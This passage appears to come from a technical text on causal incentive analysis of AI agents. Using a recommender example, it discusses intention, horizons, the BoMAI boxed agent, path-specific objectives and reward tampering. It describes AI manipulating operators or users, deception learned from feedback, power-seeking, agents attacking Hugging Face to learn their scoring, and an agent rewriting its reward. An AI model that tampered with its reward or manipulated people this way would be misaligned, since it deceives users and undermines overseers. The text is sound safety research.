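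$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[\mathcal{U}_{Y_{\pi}}] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}].$$

On the left, the agent follows the alternative policy, but the variables in $Y$ take the values they would have had under the actual policy. In the original two-session recommender, the actual policy shows the partisan article and the alternative shows the balanced one. If opinions are held at what they would be after the partisan article, the balanced article earns $0.56 + 0.59 = 1.15$, which is more than 1.14, so the recommender intends to influence the reader's opinions. If first-session clicks are instead held at what they would be for the partisan article, the balanced article earns $0.55 + 0.50 = 1.05$, which is less than 1.14. The recommender therefore does not intend to influence first-session clicks, although they have an instrumental control incentive.

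The results also differ when the balanced article earns 0.66 clicks today. The recommender then shows the balanced article instead of the partisan one. Even if the partisan article were guaranteed to leave opinions as the balanced article would, it would earn only 1.05 clicks, compared with 1.16 for the balanced article. The recommender therefore does not intend to influence opinions, though it still has an incentive to.

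Despite these differences, intention and instrumental control incentives have the same graphical criterion. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend to cause an outcome of a variable only if a directed path runs from its decision through that variable to a utility. Without the path, guaranteeing the outcome would change nothing, so the variable could not belong to a smallest set. They also prove that any diagram with such a path fits some model in which the agent has the intention.

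But the two criteria may apply to different diagrams. Intention depends on what the agent believes, so a diagram used to judge intention has to represent the agent's own model of the world. In an example that Ward and colleagues take from the philosophical literature, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not intend to kill his uncle in this way, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. An accurate diagram of the recommender can therefore rule out an intention to shift opinions only if the recommender's own model matches it on the relevant arrows.

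Since an AI system's beliefs are hard to inspect, Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition. The experimenter guarantees an outcome and sees whether the agent changes its policy. If the agent does, it intended that outcome, subject to the same smallest-set requirement. This definition agrees with the belief-based one if the agent adapts optimally to every change in its environment and prefers one policy to another only when the preferred policy earns strictly more.

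Real systems meet these conditions only approximately, and the test can give odd results. Ward and colleagues tried it on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When a user asked whether to chew aspirin during a suspected heart attack, the model told them to call an ambulance. When the user added that one was already on the way, the model answered the question. By the test, it had intended to get the user an ambulance, which seems right. In another exchange, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make explosives. A likelier explanation is that the added sentence alerted the model to what the text was about. The experimenter meant to change only whether the outcome was guaranteed, but the new wording also changed the information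 the model had.

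## Choosing the horizon: which incentives a short episode removes

Shortening the horizon turns some utility nodes into chance nodes. The later rewards may still occur, but training no longer adjusts the agent's decision in order to increase them. By the path criterion, an instrumental control incentive disappears if its only paths led to those rewards.

### The horizon result

To derive this for reinforcement learning in general, unroll the problem so that each state, action and reward has its own node. Arrows run from the state $S_t$ and the action $A_t$ to the next state $S_{t+1}$, and from there to the reward $R_{t+1}$. Suppose training adjusts the first action, $A_0$, to maximise the sum of the first $h$ rewards. The utility nodes are then $R_1, \dots, R_h$, and a variable $X$ can carry an instrumental control incentive only if the diagram contains a path

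$$A_0 \to \dots \to X \to \dots \to R_k, \qquad k \le h.$$

Causes come before their effects, so nothing that happens after step $h$ can lie on a path from the agent's decision to a reward within the episode. Some earlier variables also lie off these paths, such as opinions that shift during the first session but affect only the second session's clicks. The diagram shows this only if the analyst splits each state into its parts, because a single node for the whole state would always lie on a path to the next reward.

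A missing path rules out the incentive to influence $X$ whatever policy the agent follows at its other decisions, including later ones. This holds however capable the agent is. A more capable agent may find better policies, but none that does better by influencing $X$.

The number $h$ has to match what training does. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the term "incentivized episode" for the period that training directly pressures a model to care about, which may differ from what the designers call an episode. If designers treat each chatbot reply as an episode but train each reply on the user's rating of the whole conversation, the horizon is the rest of the conversation. The horizon also varies within an episode if training sums all the rewards up to the end, because the first action then has the longest horizon and the last has the shortest. An incentive can therefore be present early in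 an episode and absent later.

When only one session counts, the constructed recommender expects 0.56 clicks from the balanced article and 0.55 from the partisan one, so it chooses the balanced article. That article would still score 0.56 if the reader's later opinions were held at what they would be after the partisan article, so the recommender no longer has an incentive to influence those opinions. Counting only one session is worse for designers who also care about the second, because the partisan article gets more clicks over the two sessions combined.

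### Discounting

Designers who want an agent to give less weight to future rewards often use a discount factor $\gamma$ instead of a cut-off. Discounting makes later incentives smaller, but removes them only if $\gamma = 0$. For any larger value, the second session's reward is still a utility node, and the diagram still contains the path to it through the reader's opinions.

In the two-session example, the balanced article is worth $0.56 + 0.50\gamma$ and the partisan article is worth $0.55 + 0.59\gamma$. Influencing opinions adds $0.09\gamma$ to the partisan article's score.

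| Discount factor | Balanced | Partisan | Contribution of the shift in opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.560 | 0.550 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.610 | 0.609 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 0.810 | 0.845 | 0.045 |
| 0.9 | 1.010 | 1.081 | 0.081 |
| 1 | 1.060 | 1.140 | 0.090 |

The partisan article has the higher discounted return whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 1/9, or about 0.11. Even with discounting that heavy, the second session decides the choice because the two articles earn nearly the same reward in the first.

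Lasting effects make this worse, since they can pay in every later session. Suppose the reader keeps returning, a shift in opinions is permanent, and nothing the recommender does later changes the reader's opinions again. The shift then contributes

$$0.09\,(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots) = \frac{0.09\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$ this is 0.81 clicks, 81 times the 0.01 clicks that the partisan article loses in the first session. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 8.91 clicks.

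If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the discounted rewards after the first $k$ total at most $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$, which limits the incentives they create. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $k = 100$, that is about 0.0003. But if two actions' discounted rewards over the first hundred steps differ by less than this, later rewards can still determine which action the agent prefers. A hard cut-off at step 100 removes that influence, so an agent that expects the same score from both actions has no reason to prefer either.

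### Lasting changes that pay within the episode

A hard cut-off doesn't remove the incentive to change something if the change also pays before the cut-off. Suppose a session is long enough for the reader to finish the article, change their mind and then click on more links. In this variant, the partisan article gets 0.5 expected clicks if it doesn't shift the reader's opinions and 0.8 if it does. The probability of a shift is still 0.3, so the expected number of clicks is

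$$0.50 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.59 .$$

This is more than the balanced article's 0.56, even though the horizon is still one session. The diagram now has an arrow $O_2 \to C_1$, because the shifted opinions affect the first session's clicks. The path $A_1 \to O_2 \to C_1 \to R_1$ therefore ends in a counted reward, so the instrumental control incentive on opinions has returned. If the reader's opinions stayed as the balanced article would leave them, the partisan article would get only 0.50 clicks, fewer than the balanced article. With these probabilities, the partisan article is the better choice only if a shift adds more than 0.2 clicks within the session.

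The recommender would get the same reward if the reader's opinions went back to normal overnight, so it gains nothing from a lasting shift. But it also gains nothing from choosing a temporary shift over a permanent one, so the change can still be permanent if the opinions that produce today's clicks tend to stick.

Other things an agent acquires to finish today's task can last in the same way. A coding agent with an hour to repair a fault might obtain an administrator's password to make the repair easier, and still have the password when the hour is up. Extra computing power or money could also help with the task and remain available afterwards. If an operator rates the agent at the end of a task, the agent could gain by winning the operator's trust, which may affect how the operator treats its later work.

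How much an agent can do within an episode depends on its abilities. An analyst might leave out an arrow because winning someone's trust takes weeks, and then be wrong about an agent that can do it in ten minutes. The horizon result still holds for the diagram as drawn, but the diagram omits an influence the agent has.

These examples relate to the instrumental convergence thesis, which the AI researcher Steve Omohundro proposed in 2008. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, summarise it as the claim that an agent with a goal is likely to seek power, meaning a position from which it is easier to achieve arbitrary goals. A short horizon removes the incentive to gain power that would help only after the episode ends, but leaves the incentive to gain power that helps sooner. Cohen and colleagues propose to address the remaining incentive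 by physically preventing the agent from affecting the outside world before its episode ends.

### The boxed myopic agent

BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) is an agent design that maximises the total reward of the current episode, which can have many steps. Despite its name, it isn't myopic in the sense of counting only the next reward.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters rewards between 0 and 1. The operator can press a button to leave, but this ends the episode before the door opens, and any remaining steps get a reward of zero. A time limit ensures that every episode ends. The next episode starts only when an operator begins it, which locks the door again.

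The room has to keep both people and information from escaping. Cohen and colleagues sketch a glass chamber inside two concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum around the glass and another between the boxes. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum while the door is locked, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole installation, killing the operator. Cohen and colleagues think the hardest leak to stop is vibration through the solid support under the chamber, and they estimate that a large company could afford the design.

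In the diagram, an action in episode $i$ affects the state of the room, which determines the rewards of episode $i$. The room affects the outside world only after the operator leaves. The outside world can then affect the room and the rewards in episode $i+1$, but those later rewards don't count when the agent chooses an action in episode $i$. So no path runs from an action through the outside world to a reward in the same episode.

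Removing the agent's incentive to influence the outside world requires both the box and the short horizon. If the agent could affect the outside world during the episode, it might gain by acquiring resources there. If it counted the next episode's rewards, it might gain by persuading the operator to make outside changes that would raise those rewards. Cohen and colleagues call an agent with both restrictions unambitious, meaning that influencing the outside world doesn't help it get reward. It can still have an incentive to influence anything inside the box, including the operator.

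### From the diagram to the agent's beliefs

The agent also has to believe that the diagram is correct. BoMAI starts with a large collection of possible world-models and updates their probabilities as it gains experience. At the start of each episode, it picks the most probable model and plans with it. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead, which is more likely when BoMAI expects to learn more from it. An agent that explored for itself might try catastrophic actions to see whether they brought reward.

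Even a model that has predicted every reward correctly can give the agent the wrong incentive. After the operator leaves, the episode's rewards remain in the computer's memory. The reward might be the number the operator entered in one model and the number stored in memory in another. The two models' predictions agree as long as nobody alters the memory. But an agent that plans with the stored-number model might try to trick the operator into starting something outside that would eventually change the record. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a causal influence diagram with good properties doesn't guarantee that the agent behaves well.

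Their remedy is to make such models less probable from the start. Each world-model is a program with limited working memory during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes. A program with $\ell$ memory cells available during the episode has an initial probability proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. A small $\beta$ strongly favours programs that use little memory during the episode. A program that only predicts what happens in the sealed room can wait until the episode is over to simulate the outside world. A program that makes rewards depend on what the agent's actions cause outside presumably has to simulate the outside world during the episode, which would take more memory.

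The theorem is about benign models. A world-model is benign if the rewards it predicts correspond to something real that the episode's actions cannot affect by way of the outside world. If $\hat{\nu}^{(i)}$ is the model BoMAI uses in episode $i$, the theorem states that

$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P\big[\text{from some episode onwards, every } \hat{\nu}^{(i)} \text{ is benign}\big] = 1 .$$

The designers can make the probability that BoMAI eventually becomes and stays unambitious as close to 1 as they like by choosing $\beta$ small enough. The proof shows that the model in use eventually makes accurate predictions for the agent's own behaviour. If $\beta$ is small enough, this model also very probably ends up using no more memory than a perfectly accurate model. By assumption, any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign would need more memory than that, so the model in use must then be benign.

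Cohen and colleagues also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor would, while relying on the mentor less and less. The results need several assumptions:

- The true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the possibilities that BoMAI considers from the start. For this, the collection of models has to be so large that nobody could run the algorithm in practice.
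- Sufficiently accurate models that aren't benign need more memory during an episode than the true model.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer, and the room really does keep information in.

The evidence for the memory assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues looked at ten simulated control tasks on a public leaderboard. Measuring each neural network by the width of its widest hidden layer, they took the smallest network among the agents with above-median scores on each task. Tasks with more state variables tended to need wider networks, from a width of 8 for a task with three variables to 1,600 for one with 24. But another task with 24 variables needed a width of only 400. Network width is also an indirect measure of the memory needed to model an environment, and the comparison is between different tasks. A better test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it, but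 Cohen and colleagues found no existing data on this. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) revised the memory penalty to cover the number of internal states a program has, but kept the same assumption and evidence.

### Objections to the boxed agent

The theorem doesn't bound how long BoMAI takes to become unambitious, and it allows any finite number of dangerous episodes before then. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn early that opening the door ends its rewards, especially if the mentor demonstrates it, and long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This seems plausible, but the argument is informal and isn't part of the proof.

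The agent also has incentives inside the room. An early version of Cohen's forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019) claimed that the agent was benign in a general sense. Wei Dai objected that such an agent would still manipulate the operator's mind to get maximum reward if it could. In the diagram, the operator lies on a path from the agent's text to the reward, so neither the horizon nor the box removes this incentive. Cohen later changed the title to claim only that the agent is unambitious, since that was what he had proved.

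Dai also described a case in which the rule for ending episodes creates an incentive to give a wrong answer. Suppose an operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the right answer is yes, giving it will make the operator leave, and BoMAI will get no reward for the rest of the episode. It therefore gets more reward by answering no. Cohen conceded that the design suits only tasks that an operator can judge and reward without leaving the room.

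Another worry is that BoMAI could blackmail the operator by threatening damage in the outside world unless it got a high reward. It would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards. Cohen and colleagues reply that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. But an operator who does nothing can't use BoMAI's answers either. Cohen and colleagues add that a threat of global catastrophe is probably not the most credible one BoMAI could make.

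Paul Christiano objected that people would get answers that look good to a human but may not be good. He expected users of such a system to fall behind if others had less restricted AI advisers. Cohen replied that once an agent is unambitious, its designers can safely experiment until its answers improve. For example, an operator who has found a fault in one proposal could ask for the best argument against the next. Cohen and colleagues also suggest putting two agents in the room to argue opposite sides of a question, with both losing if the door opens early. In another variant, the agent's score depends on how accurately the operator can predict events after reading its text. This variant still needs the box, because otherwise the agent could gain by replacing the operator with someone better at predicting.

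Cohen and colleagues don't count deception as a dangerous failure, because people can discover a faulty answer and adjust the system. This assumes that nobody does irreversible harm by acting on the answer before anyone discovers the fault. The operator takes the answer out of the room after the last reward that counts toward BoMAI's objective, so BoMAI has no incentive to cause or prevent such harm.

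## Judging effects that outlast the episode

An agent with no incentive to influence a variable is indifferent to it, so the agent won't give up any reward to leave the variable alone. If the highest-scoring action happens to cause lasting harm, the agent will take it, even when the harm is great and a harmless action would score almost as well.

For example, suppose the balanced article in the one-session recommender gets 0.50 expected clicks instead of 0.56, and nothing else changes. The partisan article still gets 0.55, so the recommender now shows that one, and 30 per cent of readers leave with different opinions. The arrows are unchanged, so opinions still lie on no path to the reward. The effect on readers depends on a difference of 0.05 expected clicks, and the recommender would show the partisan article whether it shifted nobody's opinions or everybody's.

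Indifference to outside harm matters more when agents can do more. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

### Delicate and stable variables

An agent can harm something by using it as a means to reward or by affecting it accidentally. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a training objective to address the first kind of harm. It is meant for variables they call delicate, which are both subtle and manipulable. A variable is subtle if a reward for it is hard to specify, and manipulable if deliberate influence on it can easily have bad results.

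A reader's political views are subtle because there may be no acceptable ranking of them. Even where a ranking exists, the designers may not trust themselves to describe it. The law may forbid rewarding an agent for moving a variable such as a market price. A reward may also be unenforceable if the variable is the reward function itself, because a modified version might no longer punish the agent for the modification. Finally, designers may want to keep roles separate, just as judges may have to apply the law without regard to the political consequences.

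Removing the agent's incentive makes a delicate variable safe only if the variable is also stable, meaning that accidental influence is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves and others already push them in many directions. In the lowered-clicks example, however, political beliefs are not stable, because the recommender shifts 30 per cent of opinions even though it has no incentive to.

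### Removing a path from the objective

A path-specific objective counts an action's effect on reward only along chosen causal paths. To remove the incentive on a delicate variable $Z$, the designers leave out every path that runs through it. They choose a default action $\bar a$ and work out how $Z$ would develop after it. They then score each candidate action $a$ by the reward it would earn if $Z$ developed in that way regardless of $a$. If the agent has further decisions to make, the calculation assumes that it will follow the policy $\pi$ it currently expects to follow. The score is

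$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,a,\,Z_{\bar a}}\big],$$

where $Z_{\bar a}$ stands for the values $Z$ would take after the default action. The formal definition also subtracts the utility of the default action, which does not affect the ranking.

Optimising this score is equivalent to optimising ordinary reward in a diagram without the arrows that carry the action's influence into $Z$. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has no instrumental control incentive on $Z$ in the new diagram, because no directed path leads from the action to $Z$. The agent can still observe $Z$ and respond to it.

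In the same-session variant, shifted opinions bring in more clicks before the session ends, so the ordinary objective favours the partisan article by 0.59 to 0.56. If we instead treat opinions as delicate and take the balanced article as the default, the calculation scores the partisan article as if opinions had not shifted, because the balanced article doesn't shift them. The partisan article then scores only 0.50, so the recommender shows the balanced article, as it also would in the original two-session example.

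In the lowered-clicks case, the method changes nothing. The shift in opinions is a side effect, with no path from opinions to the clicks that count, so holding opinions fixed leaves the scores at 0.55 and 0.50, and the recommender still shows the partisan article.

The choice of default affects the score. If the partisan article were the default in the same-session variant, the score would be calculated as if 30 per cent of readers had shifted, and the partisan article would score 0.59 again. The recommender would still have no incentive to cause the shift, but it would also have no incentive to avoid it, because the score would be based on the same opinions whichever article the recommender showed.

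Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to estimate what $Z$ would have been.

- A policy baseline simulates what would happen under a policy that the designers trust. This is the most principled option, but it needs a good simulation of the whole system.
- A state baseline uses a rule for how $Z$ normally changes.
- A fixed state keeps $Z$ at a recorded value, such as its value now. This suits variables that change little.

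The 2021 proposal to reward a recommender using a frozen model of the reader's original opinions uses a fixed state as its baseline. Whichever baseline the designers use, the incentive returns if the estimate depends on the agent's action, even indirectly.

### What the calculation requires

The designers need a causal diagram that separates the delicate variables from the rest. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it is often unclear how to divide the real world into variables, and that deciding which ones are delicate is a moral choice. The designers must also observe the delicate variables at least partly, which is hard when those variables are beliefs.

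Even with the right diagram, experiments generally cannot determine the score when effects take more than one step. The score is then a cross-world quantity of the kind Carey describes, because the same state would have to result from the candidate action for one purpose and from the default action for another. In a simulator, designers can replay the same chance events under different actions, and further assumptions about how the possible outcomes relate make the score computable.

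An inaccurate estimate does not restore the incentive as long as the estimate does not depend on the agent's action, because no path then leads from the action to the value of $Z$ used in the score. The error still affects how well the agent performs and which side effects it causes.

A single bad outcome from ordinary behaviour shows that a variable is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues know of no general way to prove that one is stable. They also describe how instability could become systematic. If the content a reader finds most interesting would also radicalise them, a recommender that only tries to interest the reader will still radicalise them.

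### Two experiments

The first experiment uses a small artificial world in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. The agent can clear it by pushing the person into a river, which earns no reward in itself. Farquhar and colleagues treat the person's position as delicate.

An ordinary agent pushes the person in and gets a reward of 10. The path-specific agent scores its plans as if the person would stay on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person is already in the river for some other reason, it takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues also tested a path-specific agent that took a random action 10 per cent of the time and so sometimes pushed the person in by accident. Its average reward rose from 1 to 1.43, because it took the short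 way after an accident. When the researchers subtracted a penalty of 11 for each push, a penalty the agent never saw, its average was 0.9, compared with −1 for the ordinary agent. The path-specific objective removes the agent's reason to push but gives it no reason to avoid accidents or to help the person out afterwards.

The second experiment is closer to the running example. It uses a simulation by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who click on an article become more likely to return, and all users become more interested in the topics they see. Each recommender learns to predict clicks. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful recommenders replace the least successful, which favours systems that attract loyal users with predictable tastes. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, because they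 considered it fair to win loyalty through good service. They used a path-specific score to decide which recommenders to copy.

Across 100 runs of 2,000 steps each, all three baselines reduced the drift in users' preferences. They reduced accuracy only a little and had no noticeable effect on the drift in loyalty. The policy baseline, which simulated random recommendations, did slightly better than the other two. The extra calculation added less than 15 per cent to training time.

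But preferences still drifted. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because the simulation makes users like whatever they see. An accurate recommender causes more, since it shows each user the same topics repeatedly. Part of the drift is therefore a side effect of recommending well, and no choice of baseline would remove it. The experiment supports the theorem but also shows its limits. However, the simulation assumes that users' tastes are unstable, so it does not measure how unstable real readers' tastes are.

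Short tests can be misleading. Krueger and colleagues' remedy, which moves recommenders between groups of users, slowed learning, so users' preferences drifted less at first. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and preferences ended up drifting more.

### Penalising the change instead

To prevent a side effect, the designers can subtract a penalty $\lambda$ for each reader whose opinions shift. In the lowered-clicks case, the recommender prefers the balanced article if

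$$0.55 - 0.3\lambda < 0.50,$$

which means that $\lambda$ must be greater than about 0.17. The table compares the objectives, using a penalty of 0.2.

| Objective | Lowered-clicks case: balanced, partisan | Same-session variant: balanced, partisan |
|---|---|---|
| This session's clicks | 0.50, **0.55** | 0.56, **0.59** |
| Path-specific, balanced default | 0.50, **0.55** | **0.56**, 0.50 |
| Clicks minus penalty | **0.50**, 0.49 | **0.56**, 0.53 |

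The penalty works in both cases, but it gives the recommender an instrumental control incentive on the reader's opinions that it didn't have before. The recommender now gains by holding opinions fixed, because the diagram has a path from the article through opinions to the penalty, which is part of the utility. In the lowered-clicks case, the balanced article would score 0.44 instead of 0.50 if opinions ended up as the partisan article would leave them.

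Penalising every change of opinion is a problem when readers would have changed their minds anyway. Suppose that 40 per cent of them would do so because of events in their own lives, independently of what they read, and that the penalty is 0.5 for any reader whose opinions change. Add a third, soothing article that gets only 0.45 clicks but prevents all changes of opinion. The balanced article now scores $0.50 - 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.30$. The partisan article leaves 58 per cent of readers with changed opinions and scores 0.26. The soothing article would rank last without the penalty, but with it scores highest, at 0.45, so the recommender shows it and stops people from changing their minds.

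The designers could instead penalise departures from what the reader's opinions would have been after the balanced article, much as an impact incentive measures distance from a baseline. The balanced article would then score highest, at 0.50, ahead of the partisan article at 0.46. The soothing article would score 0.25 because it would be penalised for each change of mind it prevented. But the recommender would still have an incentive to control opinions, now to keep them in line with the designers' forecast. If a reader changed their mind for a reason missing from the forecast, the recommender could raise its score by changing it back.

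Farquhar and colleagues distinguish their approach from methods that discourage an agent from changing its environment for any reason. The two approaches suit different variables. A penalty can protect an unstable variable, but the designers have to decide how heavily to penalize changes to it, which is hard if the variable is subtle. Neither approach is well suited to a variable that is both subtle and unstable, as political opinions may be.

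A penalty also requires the designers to measure opinions, and the method of measurement can change the answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports experiments on the human judgements used to train AI systems, in which training people to follow a particular preference model significantly shifted their expressed preferences towards it. Even minimal changes to the interface could have an effect. A recommender whose penalty depended on a survey could reduce that penalty by influencing the answers without protecting the opinions behind them.

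### Preferences that the system can influence

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study a wider version of this problem, in which the person's standard of evaluation changes. They represent what a person wants at a given time as a reward function, which the AI system's actions can alter. The person may then judge the same action differently at different times.

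Carroll and colleagues define an incentive for influence more broadly than the path criterion does. Under their definition, an objective creates one if every optimal policy makes the person's reward function develop differently than it would if the system did nothing. Like the definition of an impact incentive, this covers side effects, including the shift in the lowered-clicks case if showing the balanced article counts as doing nothing. They chose the broader definition because they doubt that real domains are stable enough for side effects to be harmless, and they cite Farquhar and colleagues' recommender experiment as evidence.

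They find that shortening the horizon can reduce influence by leaving the system too little time to carry it out or to benefit from it. A shorter horizon can also increase influence by hiding later downsides that would have deterred the system.

In one example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates further exposure at +100. Over more than two steps, a system that adds up Bob's ratings does best by converting him. A myopic system counts only the first rating, so it would leave him alone. But if Bob already believed the theories, the myopic system would keep showing them to him.

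Clickbait is the opposite case. It gets more engagement now but makes users lose trust in the recommendations, which lowers engagement later. A myopic recommender shows clickbait, while one with a longer horizon shows proper news until its last step and then switches to clickbait, because the last action before any cut-off has no later rewards to protect.

A path-specific objective can overlook the same harms. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including one that judges each step by the preferences the person would have had without the system's influence. They consider it similar to the objective proposed by Farquhar and colleagues, and a system that optimizes it also recommends clickbait. The objective is calculated as if users keep trusting the system, so the system isn't penalized for losing their trust.

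The constructed recommender can fail in this way too. Suppose the balanced article still gets 0.50 clicks per session, but readers whose opinions shift make 0.2 clicks in the second session instead of 0.8. Over both sessions, the partisan article then gets $0.55 + 0.41 = 0.96$ clicks and the balanced article gets 1.00, so an ordinary two-session recommender avoids the shift. A path-specific recommender with the balanced article as its default scores the partisan article at $0.55 + 0.50 = 1.05$ and shows it. Removing the path removed a reason to protect readers' opinions as well as any reason to exploit them.

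None of the eight objectives avoids both undesirable influence and excessive caution in every example. Judging everything by the person's initial preferences can lock those preferences in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers record his preferences, the optimal policy keeps him one, even if he later changes his mind by chance. Requiring preferences to develop exactly as they would without the system prevents influence, but in most of the examples it makes doing nothing the only optimal policy. Carroll and colleagues also propose allowing influence only when every version of the person would prefer the result to the system's doing nothing, but this also often leaves inaction as the only choice. Because the examples are small and use numbers the authors chose, they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would.

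Like the chatbot trained on ratings of whole conversations, a recommender can have a longer horizon than it appears to. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by its predicted effect on watch time for the whole session. Maximising a single prediction at each choice looks myopic, but that prediction depended on the videos YouTube would recommend next. Carroll and colleagues show that if designers repeatedly retrain the predictor on the latest system's results, and its predictions are accurate enough, the system approaches the policy a long-horizon learner would find. Real recommenders meet these conditions only roughly, and Carroll and colleagues leave open how much that weakens the effect.

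Later work has looked for such influence in language models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive those users. The manipulation was incentivised rather than a side effect, because influencing users was a way to get better feedback. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with the rest, so a check of average behaviour could easily have missed the manipulation.

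*Position* (2026), a paper on language models and well-being, describes harm that could occur without any such plan. It argues that training on people's comparisons of responses within a single session favours agreement and reassurance, even at the expense of longer-term outcomes. The lowered-clicks recommender similarly makes a small immediate gain and causes a lasting loss that its objective leaves out.

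Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, conclude that designers should govern how preferences develop instead of treating them as fixed. They want any changes in people's values to be ones those people would endorse on reflection, and to be protected against manipulation. But if designers put that goal into a system's reward, people's preferences lie on a causal path to the reward, and the system has an incentive to influence them. Whether that influence is good for people depends on how well the designers have specified which changes are desirable.

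## Removing the incentive to tamper with the reward

So far, nothing the recommender did could affect the counting program $K$, which turns clicks into reward. Suppose instead that the partisan article's page carries a script that rewrites $K$ to add one click to each session's count. The partisan article then scores 1.55 and the balanced one 0.56. A horizon of one session doesn't remove the incentive to tamper, because the extra click is counted within that session. In the diagram, the new path is $A_1 \to K \to R_1$.

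*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) calls this reward tampering. An agent can tamper with the program that computes the reward (the implemented reward function) or with the information that program receives. The script above rewrites the program, but another script could send it a fake click instead. Both would earn the same reward, but a remedy for one can fail completely against the other.

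### The reward function as a variable

Reinforcement learning usually takes the reward function as fixed. Everitt and colleagues make it a variable, with its own node at every step. Let $\Theta_t$ be the reward function in place at step $t$ and $\Theta_*$ the intended one. In state $S_t$ the agent receives $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$, while the designers would like it to receive $R(S_t;\Theta_*)$. The distribution

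$$P(\Theta_{t+1} \mid \Theta_t, \Theta_*, S_t, A_t)$$

describes how the function changes from one step to the next. It covers both the agent's interference and the user's corrections, which depend on what the user intends.

The action $A_1$ can now affect the next reward in two ways. The path $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$ runs through the state of the world, which is how the designers want the agent to earn its reward. The path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$ runs through the reward function, so by the path criterion, an ordinary agent can have an instrumental control incentive on its own reward function. It has no such incentive if the function already gives the maximum reward in every state, because changing it would gain the agent nothing.

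An agent can influence the reward function without tampering with it. For example, the designers want it to go to its user for corrections, which influence the function. Everitt and colleagues therefore start from the conditions under which the designers expect the implemented function to match the intended one, for example that the agent doesn't edit the program or avoid the user. The agent tampers if it influences the function by breaking one of these conditions. The designers choose the conditions and decide which part of the world to call "the reward function", so two analysts could disagree about whether an act was tampering.

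Animals can do something similar to reward tampering. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains that stimulated the pleasure centre when the rats pressed a button. The rats pressed the button so persistently that they forgot to eat and sleep. A hypothetical machine that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer could design its own update, with a reward function that always returns the maximum. If designers train the reward function on human feedback, an agent can also tamper with that feedback. Decoupled approval addresses this problem.

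In 2021 Everitt and colleagues thought that most reinforcement learning agents were not capable of serious tampering with their rewards. That is less reassuring after the attack on Hugging Face, which METR attributed mainly to the agents' apparent attempt to learn how they were scored. Learning how a scorer works is different from altering it, but it would help an agent that tried to alter it.

### Rocks and diamonds

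Everitt and colleagues illustrate each design on a small grid. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them, and the user wants diamonds in a goal area and no rocks there. Two numbers, each with its own tile on the grid, determine the reward at each step:

$$R_t = \Theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \times (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta^{\text{rock}}_t \times (\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

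Each number is either +1 or −1 and flips when the agent stands on its tile. When the agent walks over the user's tile, the numbers take their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. At the start they are reversed, so the function rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. The designers' conditions are that the agent doesn't walk around the user and doesn't step on the number tiles.

An optimal standard agent, meaning one that maximises the reward it receives, breaks these conditions. It sets both numbers to +1 and then pushes rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

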